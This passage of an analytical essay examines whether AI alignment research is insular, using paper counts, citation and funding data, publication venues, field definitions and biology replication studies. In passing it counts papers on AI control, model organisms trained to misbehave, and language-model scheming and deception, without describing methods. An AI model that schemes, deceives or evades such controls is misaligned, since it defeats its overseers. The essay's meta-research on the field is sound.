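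The figure of 120 is probably too low, because acknowledgments often miss indirect support. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $660,000 to MATS for research projects by its winter 2024–25 fellows. A fellow who thanked MATS but not its donors would add nothing to Open Philanthropy's count. The tracker has a similar indirect link, since its creators had a grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses with Coefficient Giving's support.

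*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* also relies on the acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. It treats its funding figures as a lower bound because authors sometimes forget to disclose support, and companies may contribute computing power, data or access to models instead of money.

None of these counts can show whether Open Philanthropy's grants influence what researchers conclude. An analyst could test whether its grantees cite one another's papers disproportionately, but would need a baseline. In the Big Tech study, papers with every kind of funding disproportionately cited papers with the same kind. This preference was weakest among industry-funded papers, which cited one another 2 percentage points more than average, even though the study's full title refers to "greater insularity". It was stronger among papers with public or non-profit funding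 and those with no declared funding. Some preference among Open Philanthropy's grantees would therefore be normal.

### New researchers or a wider label

The growth in papers without a link could mean that outsiders have started working on alignment problems. It could also mean that the core of the field still publishes elsewhere, while other researchers now apply the label "safety research" to work they would have done anyway.

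The mix of topics suggests that some of the growth comes from applying the safety label to familiar kinds of machine learning research. The model assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Four topics account for 73% of the papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave (286). The CSET citation map showed that interpretability and robustness already had large literatures in ordinary machine learning, and training from human feedback has since become routine.

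Topics closer to the field's distinctive worries are nearly absent. Nine papers cover AI control, the design of safeguards that work even if a model tries to subvert them. Five cover model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Another 34 cover scheming and deception, bringing the total to 48, or 2% of the safety papers. Summerfield and colleagues complained about overlapping authors in research on scheming, so we can infer little about the literature they criticised from the falling share of linked papers.

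These counts are probably too low, because each paper is counted under only one topic. A control paper that tests ways to catch a misbehaving model could easily be among the 53 papers on monitoring, and a paper on a model organism built to deceive could be under scheming. Control and model organisms are also recent topics, and conference papers appear months after the research. But even if all 53 monitoring papers were about control, the total would be only 101, or about 4%.

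The linked share could also have fallen without any outsider taking up these topics. Suppose half of the papers on the field's core topics have a link, compared with a tenth of the papers on robustness and similar subjects. If core topics make up half of all safety papers, the linked share is 30%. If they shrink to 15% of the papers because robustness research grows faster, the linked share drops to 16%, even though it stays the same within each group.

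The alignment track at AAAI, a general AI conference, shows how broadly the label "alignment" can be applied. AAAI (2025) included the track in its 2025 conference, and it ran again in 2026. *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a listing in the computer science bibliography dblp, has 106 papers from the 2026 track, including papers on diagnosing melanoma, colour perception in vision models, essay writing in Chinese and attacks on stock-prediction models. The track includes these papers even though, according to AAAI's call for papers (2025), reviewers would ask whether a submission addressed a problem central to developing safe AI systems aligned with human values.

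Other papers in the same track are plainly about alignment. They cover deception by language models, how fine-tuning an AI agent can accidentally misalign it, and whether confirmation bias undermines scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Only about a dozen names appear on more than one of the 106 papers, and none on more than two. One year of one track is a small sample, but the papers don't seem to come from the same small group of authors.

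The core of the field still publishes at the general conferences. The number of papers linked to the listed organisations rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, even without NeurIPS. The organisers of a safety meet-up at ICLR reported that similar events at the three conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew 150 to 300 people.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different topics. Outsiders have clearly taken up problems for which machine learning already had methods, but there is much less sign of them in research on scheming and control. The tracker's public data could help settle the question. The model rated how central safety was to each safety paper on a seven-point scale. If the label has spread to less relevant work, those ratings should have fallen over time. Calculating the linked share separately for each topic would show whether outsiders have entered the core topics or only the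 adjacent ones.

### Why some researchers avoid conferences

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, urged safety researchers outside universities and AI companies to publish at machine-learning conferences. In his LessWrong post *Publish or perish* (2023), he wrote that they said they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and none of them had the time or motivation to do it. Transformer later presented these as the reasons such researchers tend to give, but Krueger called his post a stylised account of "a few conversations", so it is evidence only that some researchers held these views.

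Only the remark about having enough people to talk to is a sign of insularity. The other answers could come from anyone who is busy and has no academic training. Krueger suspected, however, that not publishing also protects researchers by creating a "moat", so that newcomers have to go through the people already in the area and nobody with more skill shows that the work is wrong.

Commenters replied that anyone can read a forum post, whereas many journals charge for access, and that formatting a paper is boring. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of people's behaviour, not necessarily their motives. The replies weaken his claim about gatekeeping but not his point about competition, because an expert who never visits the forum is unlikely to refute what is on it.

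Speed is the reason researchers gave Transformer most often. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a long time in frontier AI. AAAI's 2026 alignment track fits his estimate, with full papers due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November. The conference opened on 20 January 2026.

Authors can post a preprint on the day they submit, so review need not delay anyone who wants to read the work. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. A preprint still takes time to write, which was the concern Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

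Writing a paper can take much longer than writing a post. Issa Rice spent perhaps 20 hours on a blog post about the case for agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research, then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Coauthor David Manheim added another 20 to 60 hours. Manheim thought the extra text, figures and citations improved the work, but the scholarly style and the struggle with typesetting did not.

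**Whether those hours are well spent** depends on what work they displace. One alignment researcher who commented on *Publish or perish* thought that for some projects, aiming for a conference would cut the useful work by half or more. He compared alignment to climate modelling, where experts should spend most of their time working with other experts in their own jargon. Manheim replied that researchers easily convince themselves they are making progress when peer reviewers would quickly find that the work is incomplete or repeats something the researchers had never read. He also argued that publication mostly benefits other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little.

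Manheim's argument seems stronger the more alignment researchers overlook earlier work, as language researchers complain they do. Outside review is meant to find mistakes the author has missed, so an author can't judge its value by whether the work already seems sound. Some projects may not need a conference paper, but someone who has never submitted one has little basis for deciding that reviewers would add nothing.

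Peer review has many critics. A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong said that public comments produce far more analysis, and faster, than a private exchange with reviewers. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers give papers to ChatGPT so often that ICML added an extended statement condemning the practice. A machine-learning researcher agreed that conference reviewing was "atrocious" but found research on LessWrong even harder to understand than academic papers. Another commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, some of whom said they couldn't even call the work wrong because it contained too little code or mathematics.

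**Posting to arXiv** is a compromise that avoids conference review but makes a paper easy to find and cite. A consultant who used to summarise evidence for governments and companies said that such summaries almost always excluded work that scholarly search engines didn't index. But arXiv's moderators also reject some submissions. They twice turned down Neel Nanda's analysis of "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. He first submitted the blog post as a PDF, then had it properly typeset and tried again. Some alignment work is therefore missing from the usual databases because researchers submitted it and outsiders rejected it.

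Researchers can also reach outsiders without publishing in the outsiders' venues. The commenter who made the comparison with climate modelling had written no peer-reviewed papers in two years of full-time alignment work, but he read neuroscience papers closely and discussed them with their authors. He thought this had made his ideas better known among neuroscientists than journal articles would have. He seems unusual, as Manheim pointed out, but a study of venues would count him as completely closed.

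### Venues made for alignment

Some researchers have responded by creating venues of their own. ILIAD, an alignment conference with about 120 attendees, took place in Berkeley in 2024 and published nine workshop papers the following spring. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers report that academics call alignment research sloppy and uninformed by earlier work, while alignment researchers call academia slow and unwilling to confront the hard problems. The organisers see substantial truth in many of these complaints and want a venue that connects the two groups.

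The organisers' first attempt had some of the faults they hoped to avoid. The papers appeared more than eight months after the conference, so the process took longer than AAAI's. Each author who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random. The papers therefore went to other participants instead of outside experts, and reviewers often lacked the relevant expertise.

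The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this experiment, has a better plan for reaching outsiders. Its founders announced it in *An Alignment Journal* as a home for theoretical research that needs more scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit machine-learning conferences. Its staff say they chose a journal over a conference partly because they want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whereas conferences can recruit reviewers from submitting authors. They intend to pay most reviewers $500 to $2,000 per paper. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, might earn $600. The staff acknowledge that outsiders may see these payments as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

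The senior editors listed by the Alignment Journal have varied backgrounds. They include Vanessa Kosoy, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Andrew Saxe, a professor of theoretical neuroscience at University College London; and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who also helped chair AAAI's 2026 alignment track. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the journal's first year. Coefficient Giving describes the fund as independent of itself, so the journal slightly reduces the field's reliance on that one donor. The founders were inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

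A dedicated venue lowers insularity if it attracts work that would otherwise stay on a forum. The journal requires authors to post a preprint, and it will give articles the permanent identifiers that citation databases use. Both would make forum research easier for outsiders to find. But the journal doesn't accept papers that have appeared in full elsewhere, so a paper that goes to the journal instead of NeurIPS misses the conference's general audience. The tracker would also count that move as a decline in safety research at the main conferences.

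The journal will probably not review papers on AI ethics or governance for now, so it won't do much to narrow the divide that Roytburg and Miller measured. It also rejects evaluations of models that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance, which could rule out many experiments on control and model organisms, but it welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems. The journal most clearly benefits subjects such as agent foundations, which has only 27 papers in the tracker.

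Reviewing rules can also make a field look more insular. AAAI asks whether a submission to its alignment track "situate[s] itself within the field of AI Alignment" and discusses earlier approaches. This is a sensible way to stop newcomers from reinventing methods, but it encourages authors to cite alignment papers, which raises the share of citations within the field. An analyst comparing the track with the main conference might mistake this effect for evidence of a closed community.

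Specialised venues don't have to isolate a subject. Interpretability has its own track at the language-processing conference ACL, yet Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations to the track's papers come from outside it. But the track, like AAAI's, is part of a much larger conference that people who work on other subjects also attend. A separate journal has to attract them some other way. One reader of *An Alignment Journal* thought phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" made the announcement sound aimed at LessWrong users. The founders replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language.

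The founders have also promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. To find out whether the journal makes the field less insular, they would need to report how many reviews come from people who have never published on alignment, and ask authors where they would otherwise have sent their papers.

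## Work the databases miss and the shifting boundary of the field

Any measure of insularity depends on which documents the analyst collects. Studies of AI safety have mostly collected papers, though much of the field's writing is on forums, and they differ widely in what they count as part of the field. Either choice can make the same researchers look more or less insular.

### Forum posts

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to collect the field's writing wherever it appeared. They found 707 papers on arXiv and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, so an index that covered arXiv but not the forum would have missed 75% of these items. They also gathered blogs, newsletters, wikis, reports and transcripts of talks, which bring the total to 6,062 items, 12% of them arXiv papers. That percentage exaggerates how much research an arXiv index would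 miss, because authors often posted or announced the same work on the forum, and one of the blogs, with 278 posts, is mostly about consciousness.

Even 75% may be too high, because the list of papers looked incomplete. The number of arXiv papers in it fell sharply after 2019 while the number of posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's main AI section. If all 4,621 papers it found are alignment research, posts were only 29% of the papers and posts combined.

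But many of them probably don't belong. The classifier scored 0.75 in testing, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and a filter that rough will let in a lot of ordinary AI research. The share that an index would have missed in 2022 was therefore probably between 29% and 75%. It has probably fallen since, because the main machine-learning conferences now publish many more safety papers.

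The missing posts also differed from the papers in content. Kirchner and colleagues sorted both into five groups by the similarity of their text, and found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. A few people wrote much of the theory. In the group on the foundations of alignment, the five most prolific authors wrote up to 444 of the 988 items (45%), or fewer if they wrote some together. In the group on language models and similar tools, the top five wrote at most 75 of 593 (13%). An index without the forum would have left out much of the writing that best fits the critics' description of a small circle.

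### Why later studies leave posts out

One reason for leaving work out is quality control. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them found through Web of Science and Scopus, which mainly cover peer-reviewed research. It excluded forum posts and all but the most influential preprints, and warned that a comprehensive analysis would need to include the forums.

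Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints for their later comparison of safety and ethics because the newest safety research often skips peer review. With preprints included, the number of safety papers rose to 1,780, though some of the increase came from searching 20 months later. They noted that new work also comes out as blog posts but didn't add any.

Databases also miss posts for a practical reason. The database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has grown to nearly 4,000 papers by following references from paper to paper. This method rarely finds posts, which usually lack formal reference lists. When a reader asked about posts, the database's creator replied that there seemed to be no good systematic way to collect them, but later began working on one.

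The method can miss formal research too. The database had nothing from Distill, the online journal that published OpenAI's early mechanistic interpretability research. It also lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the website that continued this work at Anthropic. It did include other papers from the site, but a former member of the team behind it had overlooked them because their arXiv copies had almost no citations. People presumably cite the web versions, so a database that counts only citations to the arXiv copies can make widely read papers look ignored.

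Poor metadata is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for LessWrong. A public copy of the site, *lesswrong 260509*, has 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments on all subjects. It records authors, dates and scores, and which comment replies to which. An analyst would still have to extract the links from each post and identify the posts about alignment, but language models can now do much of that work.

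Company posts are easier to collect because they come from a few known websites. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) combined OpenAlex, an open database of papers and citations, with research posts from Anthropic and OpenAI. It left out promotional material and posts that only repeated a paper. It also did not collect papers from Meta's website, and it says that it probably underestimates corporate research as a result. Uneven coverage can make one company look more productive or more insular than another only because its website was searched and the other's was not.

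### What the omission does to the results

Leaving out posts probably makes alignment research look more open than it is. Suppose each of the 707 papers has 30 references, 40% of them to alignment work, and each of the 2,138 posts has six links, 80% of them to alignment work. The within-field citation share would be 40% for the papers alone and 55% for papers and posts together. These rates are invented, but it is plausible that posts refer to alignment work at a higher rate than papers do. People who post on the Alignment Forum write for readers who already know the field, and have no reviewer asking them to discuss related work from other fields.

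However, the posts may also contain much of the field's open disagreement. Papers contain little of it, at least between safety and ethics, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found few papers in either field that mainly attacked the other. LessWrong has about 20 comments for every post, and commenters don't need to be as polite as people writing papers. For example, a citation index would contain none of the argument in the comments on David Krueger's *Publish or perish*.

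An analysis without posts could therefore underestimate how much alignment researchers cite one another, which favours the field, and how much they argue, which favours its critics. These errors don't cancel out, because insulation from outsiders and the suppression of doubts are separate parts of the groupthink charge. Arguments on the forum would be evidence against the suppression of doubts even if everyone involved was an insider, but they would be evidence against insulation only if some of the critics came from outside. Someone could check whether any did by sampling comment threads and looking up what the critics had published elsewhere.

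Private documents and chat are worse, because they usually leave no trace. Kirchner and colleagues list both among the field's channels of communication, but the examples they cite were eventually made public, such as Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when powerful AI might arrive and a set of online conversations published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody can say whether including the rest would make the field look more or less insular. A draft may go only to friends, or an outside expert may read it and raise an objection that changes the paper. Acknowledgments sometimes name the people who commented on a draft, so they could provide a partial record.

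### How the field changes with its definition

Even with a complete collection of documents, researchers would need a rule for which ones count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a deliberately broad rule, which includes research on making AI systems do what they are supposed to do "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This covers alignment with human values, but also explainability, biased data, noisy inputs and testing. Staff at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, labelled sample articles by hand. ETO used the labels to develop a classifier, then ran it on a huge collection of research.

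By this definition the field is large and fairly conventional. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. Prominent topics in ETO's earlier analysis included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

The definition also normally excludes research agendas, and ETO says that papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future research are less likely to qualify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the field's most influential papers, is largely a research agenda, so it might not count as AI safety research under a strict reading of the rules.

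ETO's results have also shifted without any announced change in the definition. The earlier analysis found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, 40% with American authors. The later one found 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, 30% with authors at American organisations. Those percentages give about 12,000 and 13,500 American articles, so only about a tenth of the extra 15,000 would be American, which is hard to believe when five of the six years are the same. ETO's underlying data probably changed too, and ETO warns that some articles lack information about the authors' countries.

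Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They found 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, of which 266 appeared from 2018 to 2023. ETO, using a broader definition of the field, counted 45,000 for those same six years, about 170 times as many.

The leading institutions are different too. The universities of Louisville and Oxford are tied for first in the Scopus study, with 25 documents each. Louisville's position appears to depend on one person, Roman Yampolskiy, who works there and also has 25 documents in the collection. Google and DeepMind have seven each. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list of leading institutions, though both are prominent in the canon of 200 papers that Anna Thieser and her colleague mapped.

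A phrase search misses safety research that uses other words and picks up papers that use the search phrase for something else. One of the 20 most cited documents in the collection is a review of aircraft batteries. The most cited document has 104 citations, whereas about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems*, which has "AI safety" in its title but came out as a preprint.

The search would also affect any coauthorship network. The Scopus documents have an average of 3.55 authors, and 19% have only one. The papers in Thieser's canon average at least nine. A network built from the Scopus documents would almost certainly be more fragmented than one built from the canon, because each paper would have fewer coauthors linking it to others.

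Silva took a third approach, matching the definition to the one AI companies use in their safety policies. It covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and puts general research on reliability in a separate class. Silva calls the definition a design choice and admits that it partly guarantees that research on race will fall under ethics. Other findings, such as how rarely safety papers mention race, don't depend on that choice.

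| Rule for inclusion | Period | Safety papers | Prominent topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition, applied by a classifier to AI research in general | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | Fairness, data poisoning, explainability |
| "AI safety" or "safe AI" in a Scopus record | 1995–June 2025 | 608 | Reinforcement learning, deep learning, language models |
| Misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | Interpretability, red-teaming, alignment training |

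Some of these differences come from the databases and periods rather than the definitions. None of the three rules is obviously correct, because people in the field disagree about the field's purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation would then count, as would work on human extinction.

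Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast this broad view with two narrower ones they find in the field. Some researchers limit AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems, which excludes most work on bias and privacy. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes Nick Bostrom's theoretical arguments about superintelligence and proposals to license large models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad view partly because it explains what the field's familiar topics have in common. They also think it would reduce more harm, because a field's boundary influences which research gets priority and which experts policymakers consult.

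Their argument complicates studies of insularity because the definition of AI safety determines which collaborations count as outside ties. On the broad view, most AI ethics research is AI safety research, so a safety researcher who writes a paper with an expert on algorithmic bias is working with another insider. If AI safety covers only catastrophes, that coauthor is an outsider. The divide that Roytburg and Miller measured would therefore be a split within one field on the broad view and a separation between AI safety and outside research on the narrow view, even though the authors and papers are the same.

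Widening the boundary of the field can raise or lower the within-field citation share. It adds papers that may cite mostly ordinary machine learning, which would lower the share. But it also counts some of alignment researchers' existing references, such as those to work on robustness, as within the field, which raises it. Readers can't tell which effect is larger unless the analyst reports the share under more than one definition of the field.

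Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that the boundaries of a discipline influence what its members are expected to read and whom they work with. If so, conferences and funders that adopt a narrow definition may make the field itself more insular, beyond the definition's effect on the measurements.

### When a method becomes standard

The boundary can also move because an idea succeeds. Learning from human feedback, now a routine part of building language models, began as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly.

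A 2026 history of the field, posted on LessWrong, reports an arXiv search for the common names of the human feedback method. The search found 25 papers in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. A separate search for AI safety papers in general found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. The number of human feedback papers grew 71-fold over that period, while the number of safety papers grew about 11-fold.

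The 71-fold figure partly reflects changing vocabulary. One of the search terms, direct preference optimisation, names a method that researchers introduced in 2023, and earlier papers on learning from people's preferences may have used none of the terms. But the rise from 275 to 1,777 in the two years after 2023 is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. The history's author concluded that the topic had disappeared from safety discussions because it had succeeded.

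Whether the 1,777 papers still count as safety research depends on the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask whether a project aims to reduce harm, so a paper on making a chatbot write better code would fail their test even if it used the same method as an earlier safety paper. ETO includes alignment with human intentions but says that papers are less likely to qualify if they present higher benchmark scores as their main achievement.

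The motives behind a paper are hard to judge from an abstract. Silva used a language model to check whether safety was a real goal of each paper or only a side note, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. A second model agreed with 85% of such decisions across safety and ethics papers, but the agreement corrected for chance was only 0.46 out of 1. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. Silva's final collection still has 398 papers on alignment training.

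An invented field shows what happens when such a topic does disappear. Suppose the field has 400 papers with 40 references each, and 100 of those papers are about human feedback. Those 100 papers make 600 references to one another, 600 to the rest of the field and 2,800 to outside work. The other 300 papers make 600 references to the papers on human feedback, 5,400 to one another and 6,000 to outside work. Mainstream researchers cite the field 5,000 times, and 4,000 of those citations go to the papers on human feedback. An analyst then decides that human feedback is ordinary machine learning and removes it:

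| | With human feedback | Without human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| References the field makes | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| Share that go to its own papers | 45% | 45% |
| Citations the field receives | 12,200 | 7,000 |
| Share that come from outsiders | 41% | 23% |

The field looks far more ignored once human feedback is no longer counted as part of it, although nobody has cited anything differently. Outsiders were mostly interested in human feedback, so most of their citations are no longer counted either. A field will look insular by construction if its successful topics keep being reclassified as outside it. The remaining topics are those that outsiders haven't adopted because they are new, unhelpful, or useful only to people worried about advanced AI.

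The effect on what alignment researchers cite is less predictable. The papers on human feedback cited more outside work than the rest, so removing them should raise the within-field share. But the remaining papers' 600 references to them now count as outside references, and in this example the two effects cancel out. The share would have risen to 47.5% if the remaining papers had made only 300 of their 6,000 within-field references to human feedback papers, and dropped to 40% if they had made 1,200. So neither critics who accuse alignment researchers of not reading outsiders nor the field's defenders can assume that the loss of absorbed topics explains a high within-field share.

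An analyst could avoid most of this problem by fixing the boundary in advance. For example, the study could take every paper that counted as alignment research in 2021 and follow citations to those papers through 2026, whatever label the later papers carry. Mainstream adoption would then show up as growing outside interest. But the sample would miss topics that started after 2021, such as much of the current work on AI control, so it could only supplement a study of new papers.

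### References chosen by AI

AI tools complicate the data further because they can influence which papers researchers find and cite. For example, Claude helped choose the initial set of papers for the database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. The database's creator now uses it to plan new projects by having an AI read and summarise the most relevant papers.

If researchers cite what such a tool recommends, the initial selection will carry over into their reference lists. Posts and rarely cited papers, which the database tends to miss, would then be even less likely to be cited. Two laboratories that used the same tool might also cite the same papers without any contact with each other, and an analyst could mistake the overlap for evidence of a close-knit community.

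AI tools could just as easily make the field look more open. If newcomers to mechanistic interpretability had used a tool that searched all of machine learning, it might have shown them the older language research they overlooked. The within-field share of their references would then have fallen, but a reference an AI added to a draft is weak evidence that the author read the paper, let alone took its objections seriously. AI-written papers would make the problem worse, since software would choose the references and write the sentences that discuss them.

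The creator of the Claude database gives no figures on how it has changed anyone's citations. If authors recorded which references a tool suggested, an analyst could measure such effects by comparing the within-field share of those references with that of references the authors found themselves.

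## Whether closed research networks reach less reliable conclusions

Even an accurate measure of insularity wouldn't show whether insularity makes alignment researchers more likely to be wrong. To find out, someone would have to check their conclusions against an outside standard and see whether closed groups were wrong more often. Nobody appears to have done this for alignment. The closest studies come from molecular biology, where automated experiments can test thousands of published claims at once.

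### Drug-gene claims

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. It compared these claims with data from LINCS L1000, a programme of automated experiments that measured the effects of thousands of compounds on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the drug changed the gene's activity in the claimed direction.

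About 55.6% of the published claims replicated, only slightly more than the 50.3% that did when the researchers paired claims with experimental results at random. Among claims about effects that were consistent across different cells, doses and durations, 60.4% replicated.

They then looked at 2,493 claims that had consistent effects and support from more than one paper. Two scores describe the authors behind each claim:

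- **Social independence** measures how little the author lists overlap. For each pair of papers, the analyst divides the number of authors they share by the number of different people on the two papers. The score is one minus the average of these fractions.
- **Centralisation** measures how unequally authors contribute to the papers. It is the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if everyone worked on the same number of papers and rises if a few people worked on most of them.

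For example, suppose five papers support a claim and each has four authors. If two senior researchers are on all five papers and the other two authors are new each time, any two papers share two of their six authors. The overlap is 1/3 for every pair, so social independence is 0.67. These are the scores for that case and two others:

| Authors of the five papers | Social independence | Centralisation |
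|---|---|---|
| Two people on all five, two new people on each | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Five separate teams | 1 | 0 |
| The same four people on all five | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the centralisation score. A single closed team scores the same as five separate teams because its members all wrote the same number of papers.

Five papers from separate teams are better evidence than five from one team because separate teams are less likely to share a mistake. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of a flaw that affects all its papers, such as a contaminated cell line, and makes a claim look true even if it is false. If one team wrote all five papers, there is a 20% chance that the flaw explains all five results. If five teams wrote one paper each and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that flaws explain all five results is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

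Among the real papers, two about the same drug and gene agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not. This may be because authors who publish twice use the same cells and methods, or because they are reluctant to contradict themselves.

### What predicted replication

For each score, Danchev and colleagues estimated how the odds of replication (the chance that a claim replicates divided by the chance that it doesn't) differed between claims with the highest and lowest scores in the data. The odds ratio was 6.31 for social independence and 0.36 for centralisation, so claims from independent authors replicated more often and claims from centralised communities less often.

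Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than it is, but the coefficients in the preprint *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) can be used to convert them to probabilities. The predicted chance of replication falls from 69% for the least centralised communities to 45% for the most centralised, and from 69% for the most independent authors to 26% for the least independent. The 26% is strange because guessing the direction of an effect at random would be right about half the time. Either those authors were systematically wrong about the direction or the model fits poorly at that extreme.

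These figures come from models with one predictor each. The preprint also has a model with all the predictors together:

| Predictor | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with all predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 | 15.3 |
| Journal prominence | 10.8 | 2.77 |
| Social independence | 6.31 | 1.88 |
| Independence of methods | 6.30 | 0.83 |
| Independence of references | 5.53 | 0.97 |
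| Variability of the effect | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Only support in the literature and centralisation remained statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for social independence ran from 0.73 to 4.88, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. Overlapping authors could still be harmful, but overlap, shared methods, shared references and centralisation tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

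The result for popular claims is the most relevant to groupthink. If a centralised community produced all the support for a claim, the claim was about as likely to replicate as one reported in a single paper, however many papers supported it. An outsider who judged such a claim by the number of papers supporting it would therefore have been too confident in it.

Two papers supplied 796 of the 2,493 claims, almost a third. When Danchev and colleagues excluded them, centralisation still predicted failure, with an odds ratio of 0.43. But they modelled every claim as a separate observation, although the claims came from only 1,282 papers. One faulty experiment could produce dozens of wrong claims, each counted as separate evidence, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

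The direction of cause is also unclear. Outsiders may avoid a claim because it looks doubtful and leave its original authors to confirm it alone, in which case the claim's weakness would have caused the community to be centralised. Danchev and colleagues found that claims first confirmed by overlapping authors went on to have more centralised communities (0.62, against 0.40 for other claims), and suggested that dense communities may discourage outsiders. Part of the difference in centralisation is automatic, because anyone who worked on both of the first two papers already has more papers than someone who worked on one.

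Alignment research can be scored in the same way. The reference list of *Lessons from a Chimp* gives complete author lists for eight experimental papers on scheming. Their social independence is at least 0.89, and their centralisation is about 0.10, compared with the 0.12 that Danchev and colleagues give for a typical decentralised community. The scheming figures are rough, because the reference list leaves out many names and the papers don't all test the same claim.

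### Gene interactions and confident writing

Two of the same researchers did a similar study of how genes affect one another. *Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020) used claims extracted from abstracts by two programs, one with an accuracy of 95% and the other 25%. The researchers predicted which claims had the direction of an effect right, using features such as the number of separate communities that had studied the effect. Given one correct and one incorrect claim, their model rated the correct one higher 77% of the time with data from the more accurate program and 74% with data from the other.

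Correct claims tended to have support from more communities, while incorrect ones tended to come from a community that dominated research on the gene interaction, or from papers that shared authors, institutions and references. The best predictor of whether a claim was correct was whether it lay in a large, dense cluster of claims about related genes. Belikov and colleagues concluded that scientists learn more when they concentrate on the same phenomenon, but less when they share approaches and collaborators. By that reasoning, a small field can safely concentrate on a few questions if separate teams investigate them in different ways.

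The two studies are not fully independent. They share two of their four authors, which gives them a social independence of 0.5 by the researchers' own formula. Both also treat the L1000 experiments as ground truth, so a systematic error in them could affect both results. Belikov and colleagues also say that their observational data can't support strong causal claims about reforming science.

In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) used a language model to score how confidently scientists wrote the concluding sentences of their abstracts. The abstracts came from ten fields, including 4.3 million from computer science. They compared these scores with the coauthorship network of each paper's subfield over the previous ten years. They report that in most scientific and technical fields, authors in stronger echo chambers wrote with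 more certainty.

Shao and Sourati's echo-chamber score seems to measure openness instead of insularity. It is the number of coauthorships between a subfield's authors and people in other subfields, divided by the subfield's total coauthorships. A subfield with 30 outside ties out of 100 would score 0.30, and a completely closed one would score 0. Unless Shao and Sourati reversed the score before the analysis, their result means that authors in more open subfields write with more certainty.

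The study also found no significant relationship between centralisation and certainty in most fields, though in physics the more centralised subfields sounded less certain. It did not check whether the findings were correct, so it cannot show whether anyone was overconfident.

### When isolation helps

Theoretical models suggest that some isolation can help science. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method and a new one of unknown value. Each scientist used the method that seemed better, shared the results with certain colleagues and updated their beliefs. When all the scientists saw each other's results, the community agreed sooner but was more likely to settle on the worse method. In sparser networks, an unlucky early result discouraged fewer people, so somebody was more likely to keep testing the better method.

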